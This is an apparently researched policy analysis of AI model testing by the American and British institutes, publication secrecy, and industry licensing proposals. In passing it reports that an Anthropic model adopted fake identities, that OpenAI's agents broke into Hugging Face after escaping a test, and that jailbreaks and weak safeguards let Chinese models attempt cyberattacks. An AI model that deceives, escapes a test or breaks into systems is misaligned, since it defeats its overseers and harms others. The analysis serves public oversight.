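CAISI and AISI use a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so officials can compare models that took partly different tests. On their scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by

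10^(*d*/400).

Suppose an older model has even odds (50%) of solving a task. A model 200 points above it has odds of about 3.2 to one (76%), and a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one (about 91%).

Officials can use such a scale to estimate how soon an ability will spread. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about as good at cyberattack tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In another CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). A regulator that knows the usual lag can estimate how long a restriction on American developers would keep an ability out of general circulation. An eight-month delay may be long enough to repair vulnerable systems, or it may be too short to justify the restriction.

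But results in the series have to stay comparable over time. In a July 2026 study of downloadable models, UK AISI could draw on its own internal tests from 2025 because it had kept them and continued to use similar tasks. If American testing moved entirely to the NSA's secret benchmark and nobody ran the older models on it, the American series would start again in 2026. Officials could also be unable to compare results if CAISI's scores and the NSA's were held in separate systems with different access rules.

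### Asking why nothing followed

People outside government can use a published finding to press a minister for answers, and a specific finding is much harder to dismiss than a vague worry. The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Within weeks of the report, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the finding in a letter to the commerce secretary and asked how the department planned to prevent incidents with future Chinese models (Khanna 2026).

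Journalists can do the same to legislators. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) lists reasons why Congress should have been busy with AI in early September, including an AISI report that an Anthropic model had adopted several fake identities. The Senate was in recess until the 14th. The finding had reached the press, but neither it nor the more dramatic attack on Hugging Face had been enough to make Congress act.

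### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the administration implemented the executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, so the reason for the pause comes mostly from anonymous officials.

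CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) describes them all as published, but NIST's public list is much shorter, so most of the results had probably stayed with the government and the developers. The reports that CAISI did publish in the year before the halt were largely about Chinese models. The fullest, on DeepSeek in September 2025, covered security and propaganda. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

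The first known protest from Congress was a mild letter from a single Republican senator, Ted Budd of North Carolina, dated 26 June and released by his office (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd accepted the NSA's role and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that open findings help American researchers and discourage businesses from using unsafe Chinese models. He did not argue that the public needs the results to judge American developers.

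The Democrats who wrote in August went further. The five senators wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, and said that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models required a law. One of them, Adam Schiff, announced the MONITOR Act four months later. This suggests that secrecy can add to demand for legislation, although the senators were at least as worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt and to explain why CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship.

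Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for details of the unpublished testing framework, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Two Democratic senators asked in October about the industry's influence on the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

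By December publication had resumed only in part. CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 was online by mid-July, and its Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July. NIST later posted an item on GLM-5.3, which its Chinese developer had released on 14 August. ABC News's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too strong. But all three items were about Chinese models, and American ones seem to have appeared only for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment named the American models, but the Kimi K3 report gave only a pooled result for the best American models and did not name them, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

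Meanwhile, the centre kept publishing methods. In October the company Scale released a test of chemistry risks developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone with a task, and invited comments until 22 February 2027, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). These methods will be of some use to a future licensing authority, because applicants and courts will want to see an established method, but they contain no information about how any developer has behaved.

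### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knows the test tasks can train its model on them, and the score then no longer measures general ability. If the NSA bases a task on a method that foreign spies use, publishing the task reveals to those spies what the NSA knows. Publishing a report can also expose a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed.

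Even a test score alone can help an attacker choose a tool. The July report showed that Kimi K3's safeguards would not stop it from attempting an attack, and that it had completed the simulated attack in one of ten tries. The institutes published the report four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model for public download. The warning helped defenders, but it presumably helped some criminals too.

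These reasons support withholding test tasks, and withholding details of a flaw until the developer has had time to repair it, but not permanent silence about whether officials tested a model and what they concluded. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software similarly tend to tell the manufacturer first and publish after an agreed delay.

Another compromise is to publish results without names. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, reported on 15 models from three companies and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results are anonymised. Readers can see that a problem is common, but they can't ask a particular company about it. That may be enough for a legislature deciding whether to regulate an industry, but it is little use to a licensing authority that has to judge one applicant's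 record.

### What Britain publishes, and what companies publish for it

AISI gives the public more information than CAISI does. Its July study compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with its earlier results, on short tasks at four difficulty levels and on longer attacks against simulated networks. It has also published findings about American companies' models, such as the one with the fake identities, even though it depends on those companies' goodwill.

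AISI's findings also appear in the companies' own system cards. The vulnerabilities that the cards credit to AISI, and not to CAISI, are good evidence that AISI's work reaches developers. The cards are weaker as a record for lawmakers, because the developer decides what goes in them. A card that lists flaws the developer has already fixed also makes the product look safer. A reader can't tell from it whether the testers raised other problems that the developer chose not to fix.

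That missing item is probably the most useful for a debate about licensing. The power to stop a release adds little if developers always fix what testers find, but the case for it is much stronger if they sometimes release a model despite a serious warning. CAISI's recent public reports could hardly settle this, because they covered Chinese models whose developers had not sought its advice before release.

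### What a licensing authority would find in the files

Suppose that Congress creates a licensing authority in 2028 and gives it CAISI's files. If the files contain task-by-task results for identified versions of many models, the authority's staff can check how models that later caused harm had scored, and use that as some evidence for setting a threshold. They can also see which developers fixed problems promptly. If the files contain only summary scores, under agreements that limit their use to advising the developer, the staff will have to start again. The tests may still have made the earlier models safer, but only the testers and developers will have learned from them.

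Congress would first have to pass the law, and secret records are of some use for that. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models that has a classified annex, so legislators can evidently work with evidence that the public can't see. But a member who has read such an annex can't tell voters what is in it or use it to answer a company's denial in public. The report recommends, among other things, building an American alternative to the Chinese models and finding out where the Chinese models are already in use. Detailed public evidence about Chinese models tends to support policies of that kind, but it has little bearing on whether an American developer should need permission to release a model.

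A testing law could fill much of this gap with a short public register. For each model, the testing body would record the date of the test, whether the body had raised a serious concern, and whether the developer released the model before resolving that concern. The body would not have to reveal any test tasks, and it could hold back an entry for a few months if publishing it early would help attackers.

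## Which companies, auditors and legislators gain from testing, and what they ask for next

Even a short public register would need an act of Congress, and only a few groups would lobby hard over it. About five American companies would have entries in it. Audit organisations want to do some of the checking, and the security agencies already get early access to models. Most of these groups have said publicly what they want next. Their statements are a reasonable place to start, although a company that expects a law anyway has good reason to ask for a mild one.

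### What the leading developers asked for

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the date of the executive order. The company wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent, with secure funding, freer hiring rules and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI's staff would examine what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained. They could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

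This is almost purely compelled testing, with two additions. The developer would have to publish what CAISI found and how it had responded, so readers would learn when a company had released a model against official advice. Federal agencies would also have to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. That gives developers a commercial reason to want the test, since a company with an evaluated model could sell it to the government while a rival was still waiting for evaluation.

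OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which lawyers call preemption. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress can preempt state law at once, whereas CAISI would need years to work out how to measure risks such as loss of control over a model. If Congress preempted state law first, California's safety law would stop applying before the federal tests worked.

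In its blueprint, OpenAI asked for CAISI's duties to grow only as its staff, funding and powers did. This is sensible for such a small office. But the blueprint includes no way to judge when CAISI is ready, so a developer that wanted to postpone compulsory testing could argue every year that CAISI needed more time.

Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its own framework, which goes further on enforcement and relies less on government testers. Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their risk reports. These duties would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn more than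 $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic wants governments to have some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, and its framework lists options for one. A government agency could act if

1. the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
2. the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
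3. the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly; or
4. the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. This is not licensing, because a developer that had met its duties could release a model without asking for permission.

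Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from overreaching. Congress could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. Under the second limit, the agency could stop a model for being dangerous only after the developer or its evaluator had reported the danger. A government tester who thought the evaluator had missed something would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time. Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do the evaluator's job eventually. If the agency's own findings then counted as an evaluation, the limit would matter much less.

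Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter in an essay published the same day, calling for mandatory testing and writing that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. But the framework allows policymakers to start with a lighter approach and revisit the question later. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that Hashim attacked as too weak. The bill suggests that the company was prepared to accept much less than Amodei had asked for.

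Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would keep more of the work inside the industry. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that developers would fund and a federal agency would supervise. The organisation would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. It could pay market salaries, which would avoid CAISI's difficulty in hiring experts. Its board would include industry representatives and independent directors.

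At first, auditors would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditors completed their report, which would go to the organisation in confidence. Auditors would examine the models themselves once the organisation had adopted technical standards. It is unclear how binding Google wants this to be. The paper compares the new organisation to bodies that enforce rules on their members, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as voluntary.

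| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the model or the developer | CAISI tests the model, once it has the capacity; private assessors also review the developer | The developer tests the model and an independent evaluator reviews the result | Auditors check procedures first, and models later |
| Who could stop a release | Only the developer | A government agency, perhaps only through the courts | Not specified |
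| What the public sees | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | The developer's reports and the evaluator's review | The developer's safety framework, but not the audit report |
| State safety laws | Congress overrides them | Congress overrides them only with a law at least as strong | The federal government takes the lead on national security |

The other large companies have said less. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in signing a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Microsoft did not sign the accord, though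 it has agreed to let CAISI test its models. These steps reveal little about what Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX would do if Congress took up a licensing bill, because a company can agree to voluntary measures and still oppose a law that requires them.

### Rules or discretion

When OpenAI and Anthropic published their proposals in early June, the alternative for developers was still no federal control over releases. That had changed by the end of the month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Gizmodo's *The Government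 Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reported.

An article in Transformer complained that Anthropic, which had lost the use of its models earlier that month, had no way to contest the decision. Two months later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria.

A company in that position might well be better off under a licensing law. It would know the standard in advance, the authority would have to decide by a deadline, and a court could overturn a bad decision. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions on access. One of them, Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation and complained of "a moving target". David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI,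 wanted the government to interfere less, and warned that it was departing from its own strategy for winning the AI race.

Companies can want predictable rules without wanting licensing. They could ask Congress to require testing and end informal restrictions, which would give them a known procedure and let them decide whether to release. OpenAI's blueprint would come close to this, although denying CAISI a veto would not by itself stop the Commerce Department or the White House from intervening by other means. A testing law that left those other powers in place could make the companies' position worse, because they would bear the cost of the test and still face an unpredictable order afterwards. They would then have more reason to ask for a single, final licensing decision.

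The security agencies have nearly the opposite interest. Through early testing, they learn what attackers may soon be able to do and gain time to warn the operators of power stations and banks. Testing presumably also helps them find their own uses for the models. Under the present arrangement they get this access, and the White House can act on their concerns without publishing reasons. At best, a public licensing authority in the Commerce Department would share the decision with them, and it would have to defend that decision in court. The agencies have published no position on the three main bills. If they follow their interest, they will support compulsory access to models more readily than a licensing process run by someone else.

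### The market for audits

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government. Supporters hope that IVOs will hire experts more easily than the government does and will change their methods as models change. One supporter is Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Trahan, he argues for a competitive market of verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes.

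The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and that partisan influence on them has grown. On this view, an outside auditor may be better placed than a civil servant to report findings the White House would dislike. But the Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government team could be more independent than a new private industry, and also quicker, since there are only about five developers to examine.

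Auditors have a financial reason to be lenient when the developers they test choose and pay them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI safety claims now rest entirely on tests by the developers themselves or by vendors they have selected. Because there are so few developers, each is an important customer. An auditor with two clients that pay it equally loses half its income if one leaves after a harsh report. That client can then look for a more lenient auditor, which Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping".

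The Federation of American Scientists would deal with this through a federal clearinghouse, which would collect fees from developers that opted in, accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would certify private assessors and could give grants to new ones, but the Institute for Security and Technology found that the blueprint left open who would pay for compliance. Any of these schemes could create a group that wants testing to continue. If developers instead chose and paid their own auditors, that group would also want to keep the developers happy.

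Auditors have a clear interest in asking for more audits but little interest in asking for a government veto. Their business grows when the law covers more companies or requires audits more often, while a veto does not in itself bring in fees. A veto can also make their work less pleasant. If an official will refuse permission because of a bad report, the developer will fight harder over its wording, and people will blame the auditor when a model that passed does harm.

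Private auditors do not have to oppose a veto over releases. Schiff's MONITOR Act would combine licensing with independent verification organizations (IVOs), so every application would probably mean work for an auditor. The SAFE AI Act does not require approval before each release, but it would leave private auditors with less to do because government evaluators would do the testing. An auditor concerned only about income would therefore prefer the MONITOR Act, even though it is stricter about approval. A strong audit industry is more likely to resist a government laboratory that does the same work than to block licensing.

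Auditors may get their first contracts before any law requires audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported in December that the six companies in the accord had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the 31st. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Six companies are a small customer base, and because the accord is voluntary, any of them can stop hiring auditors. But once auditors have taken on staff for the work, they will have a reason to lobby for a law that makes the arrangement permanent.

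### Legislators, safety groups and the public

Testing is easier for legislators to vote for than licensing. It lets them show that they have acted on AI without having to answer for delayed products. It also gives committees an agency to question and, if they receive the results, specific findings to ask about. When Obernolte announced the FRONTIER Act in July, he promised developers "clear rules of the road". Scott Franklin, a fellow Republican, stressed that it would apply to only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

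Some members want more than that. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that by October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". This could appeal to people who dislike prior approval, because developers could still release what they like and a model would be switched off only once it was in use. Of the three main bills, only Schiff's requires approval before release.

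Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which helps the sponsors of the stricter bills and makes the deal proposed in OpenAI's blueprint harder to reach. OpenAI offered to accept federal testing as part of a package that would replace state safety laws, but Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Without a single national rule, developers lose one of their main reasons to support a testing law, and may instead try to weaken it or restore preemption.

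Testing would give safety groups public evidence and a body that they could later try to strengthen. In July, Trahan collected endorsements from some of these groups for the FRONTIER Act, even though it had no general approval requirement. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the bill a step in the right direction. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Secure AI Now said that federal pre-deployment standards for models would ideally have been in place a year earlier.

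Those groups could support a licensing bill later without contradicting themselves. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, might not join them, because he praised the bill as "light-touch" oversight that avoided micromanaging how developers build their models. The coalition for audits is therefore broader than the coalition for licensing would be, and a campaign to add a veto could lose some of its members. A sponsor's press release leaves out the bill's critics, so the collection doesn't show how many groups opposed it.

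Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported in December on a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. The article does not date the poll. Someone who wants guardrails might be satisfied with mandatory testing or might want every model to be licensed, so the poll shows support for action in general but gives legislators little help in choosing between the two.

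In the same poll, 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, which suggests that a test run by a developer, or by an auditor it chose, would not reassure many of them. In Transformer's own poll, published in the first week of December, voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. A testing law that gives officials no power to stop a release does not directly slow AI. If voters learn this and still want a slowdown, the law may not satisfy them for long.

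### What a company's support reveals

OpenAI may ask for compulsory testing because it wants testing, or because it fears something worse. Political scientists have faced a similar question about the Social Security Act of 1935. Some prominent employers supported the Act, and a number of scholars concluded that business had wanted it. In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued that these employers were largely adapting because some law was coming, and were trying to get one they could accept.

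A small calculation shows what one can learn from such support. Suppose a company puts the cost of a testing law at 10 and the cost of licensing at 40, with no law costing nothing. Let *p* be the chance that Congress adopts licensing if there is no testing law, and *q* the chance that it does so after passing one. Without the testing law, the company's expected cost is 40*p*. With it, the expected cost is

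10(1 − *q*) + 40*q* = 10 + 30*q*.

The company should back testing if 10 + 30*q* is less than 40*p*.

If *p* is 50%, the expected cost without a testing law is 20. The company will then back testing only if it thinks *q* is below one third, meaning it expects the testing law to make licensing much less likely. Its support would be weak evidence for the second forecast, at least if the company is a good judge of politics.

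Now suppose a serious incident raises *p* to 80%. The expected cost without a testing law rises to 32, and the company will back testing as long as *q* is below about 73%, so it may back testing even if it believes licensing will probably come anyway. A company that makes money from testing, for instance through federal sales, could back it with no threat of licensing at all, and outsiders would see the same endorsement in each case.

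The timing of a change can help tell these cases apart. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, California's AI safety law, in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen that law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, presented the incident as one of the company's motives. In September OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits.

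But OpenAI had partly changed its position before the incident. Its blueprint of 2 June treated SB 53 as part of the foundation for a federal law and called for annual independent audits, so the break-in can't explain either position. Possible explanations include competing state laws, the executive order then in preparation, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model and a sincere change of mind. OpenAI's new request in August was that developers monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. That request fits the incident well, because the agents had escaped during a test.

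It also fits a commercial motive. OpenAI said that tighter security had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research, so it would gain if its rivals had to do the same. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that makes AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules could become a "moat" around established developers, but that they might still be necessary. OpenAI itself warned California's governor in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young firms often could not. A testing law could create the same problem for smaller developers if it started to apply to them just as they reached the frontier.

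OpenAI's position continued to change in November, when its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A licensing authority would apply much the same principle, since a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. But Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among companies, and a company can accept such a condition without wanting a government official to decide whether it has met that condition.

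A company would give better evidence of sincerity by supporting testing when doing so required some sacrifice. For example, a developer could lobby for CAISI's appropriation in a quiet year, keep supporting a testing bill after Congress had removed preemption from it, or publish a test result that embarrassed it. So far the public record consists mostly of statements, many made while stricter proposals were under discussion. The stances in the table are therefore estimates, and another serious incident could change several of them.

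| Group | What it gains from testing | Likely stance on licensing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal sales and, if Congress agrees, one national rule; it keeps the decision to release | Against a CAISI veto in June 2026; has since accepted the idea of limits that companies agree on |
| Anthropic | Outside confirmation of its safety claims, and similar duties for its rivals | For a limited power to block, with court safeguards; willing to start with less |
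| Google | Standards that the industry helps to write, and confidential audits | Prefers an industry body under federal supervision |
| Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX | Some public confidence at low cost | Unclear |
| Smaller developers | Little, unless customers value the result | Against, if the law would cover them |
| Auditors | Fees and official recognition | For, if applicants must use private auditors; cooler if the government does the testing |
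| Security agencies | Early knowledge of what models can do | Probably prefer the present discretion to a public process run by another department |
| Legislators | Credit for acting, and evidence for hearings | Divided; more support a power to block than approval before every release |
| Safety groups | Public evidence and a body to build on | Many would probably support it, though some allies on audits would not |
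| The public | Protection that is hard to see | Wants guardrails and distrusts the companies; the polls do not settle which kind of law it wants |

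## Whether a testing body wants the power to stop a release

That table leaves out the testing body itself. AI testers could lobby for the power to stop a release, much as Social Security's early administrators lobbied to enlarge their programme. Or they could decide they don't want that power because it would make a good job worse. Political scientists disagree about what officials want, and their theories predict different choices.

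### Growth, autonomy and reputation

The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that senior officials try to enlarge their budgets because their pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with the budget. Such officials would want a veto over AI models, because licensing requires lawyers and inspectors as well as evaluators, and the authority could charge applicants fees to pay for them.

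Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that a bigger budget often brings senior officials little except more routine work to supervise. He thought they would rather run a small expert office close to ministers and leave the routine work to others. AISI is already much like that office, and having to process licence applications would make it less like one.

James Q. Wilson thought that agencies care most about autonomy. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he described an autonomous agency as one with a task clearly its own, few rivals for that task, and few outsiders able to interfere. He advised executives to avoid tasks that would bring them divided or hostile constituencies, even if those tasks came with money. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of narcotics cases, where dealers would have tried to bribe his agents.

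On Wilson's theory, a testing body should favour compelled testing but avoid licensing. A legal right to test would make it less dependent on developers, and its leaders would ideally leave collecting the fines to another agency. Licensing would give it the power to stop releases, which would turn developers, their investors and some of their customers into opponents.

Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, explains an agency's behaviour by what particular audiences think of it. In this account, officials will fight an industry if doing so impresses the audiences they depend on. In the FDA's most famous success, in the early 1960s, its reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed approval of thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, and kept it off the American market. Congress strengthened the agency's powers in 1962.

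AISI's audiences want different things from it. Developers want competent testers who can keep a secret, and the researchers it recruits from want good science. Ministers want early warnings, and Parliament wants to know that somebody is in control. AISI could disappoint several of them at once if it had a veto, by passing a model that later did harm or by holding back one that the rest of the world was already using. Without that power, it can be right about a danger and leave the decision to somebody else. AISI would be much less comfortable in that position if a developer ignored its warning and people died, because Parliament would ask what the testing had been for. So on Carpenter's theory, AISI's leaders could suddenly change their minds about a veto.

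| What officials care about | Would they want a legal right to test? | Would they want a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| A bigger budget (Niskanen) | Yes, because it guarantees work | Yes, because it needs more staff |
| Interesting work near ministers (Dunleavy) | Yes, if others do the enforcing | No, because it brings routine casework |
| Autonomy (Wilson) | Yes, because they would depend less on developers | No, because it makes enemies |
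| Reputation (Carpenter) | Probably, unless it cost them the developers' trust | Not while people respect them as advisers; perhaps after a disaster |

### Models and staff both come from developers

AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to models, and it also competes with them for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has attracted top technical people while paying less than the private sector. Some of these people have worked for developers, and some will after they leave.

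Some witnesses who give evidence to Parliament on AI have ties to both government and AI companies. On 13 October 2026 MPs heard three panels of witnesses, listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). One witness, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, and had since co-founded an organisation called Resolution. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, who was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government founded AISI.

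The usual worry about officials moving to AI companies is that they will go easy on a future employer. But these moves also make some powers awkward for a testing body to hold, as Matt Clifford's case suggests. Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research and has no regulatory role. His new job at Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a clear conflict of interest in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

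Clifford resigned on 6 September but stayed for a two-month handover. According to McDonald (2026), the science minister, Clifford had to keep out of any decision that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company during that time, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

If the chairman of a research funder needs such rules, a licensing authority would need stricter ones for every evaluator who might later join an applicant. It might have to make evaluators wait a year or more before taking such a job. Some recruits who now accept lower pay would presumably not accept a waiting period as well, so AISI's leaders have a practical reason to avoid a veto, whatever they think of licensing. The staff may disagree, since someone who left a developer over its carelessness could well want more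 power over developers.

### AISI without powers, 2023 to 2026

Sunak's government created a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, around the time of its Bletchley Park summit. In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government wrote that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. Ministers made that choice, so it is weak evidence of what the testers wanted. But AISI has kept to that role. In late 2026 it still called itself a research organisation on its website, where its two directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

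At first it was unclear whether companies would cooperate with a body that couldn't compel them. In 2024 a Commons committee worried that AISI might have trouble getting models before release, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that a Lords committee warned the same year of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

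AISI's access to models then improved without a law. Anthropic let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. By May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister had told Parliament that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including Anthropic over Mythos. AISI had also become far better funded than CAISI. Its leaders had gained access and growth without asking for regulatory powers, so even the budget-maximizing officials Niskanen described had little reason to fight for a veto over releases.

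In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Both of those subjects are politically divisive, so Wilson would have approved of dropping them, and the new name appealed to security officials. But Kyle announced the new name less than a month after President Trump took office, and a wish to get on with Washington could explain the change just as well.

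In September 2026, the US government asked developers to withhold new models, which interrupted AISI's access for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take that access for granted. A British law might not have prevented the interruption, since an American company under pressure from its own government could have withheld its model anyway, but it would at least have given the company a legal reason to refuse the request.

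Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support a British industry of AI auditors, but they do not propose to make it a regulator. The industry would be built partly around Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, which several other national institutes already use. They also want AISI to do more research on ways to verify developers' claims about their systems. Ministers would have to widen its remit for some of this work. If they did, AISI could become larger and more influential, and it would have the support of thousands of people in the audit industry without opposition from any developer.

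### The bill that did not come

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. The bill would have given AISI a firmer claim on access and some protection from ministers, without requiring it to block anything. Wilson would expect AISI's leaders to want something close to this.

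No such bill appeared. A witness complained to a parliamentary committee that the consultation was late again and that the government had said the bill would cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's" (UK Parliament). The Guardian reported in September 2026 that a law on pre-release testing had been considered under Starmer but had lapsed. In a Lords debate that June, a speaker said that "wait and see" had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to the speaker, the government argued that it was too soon to legislate.

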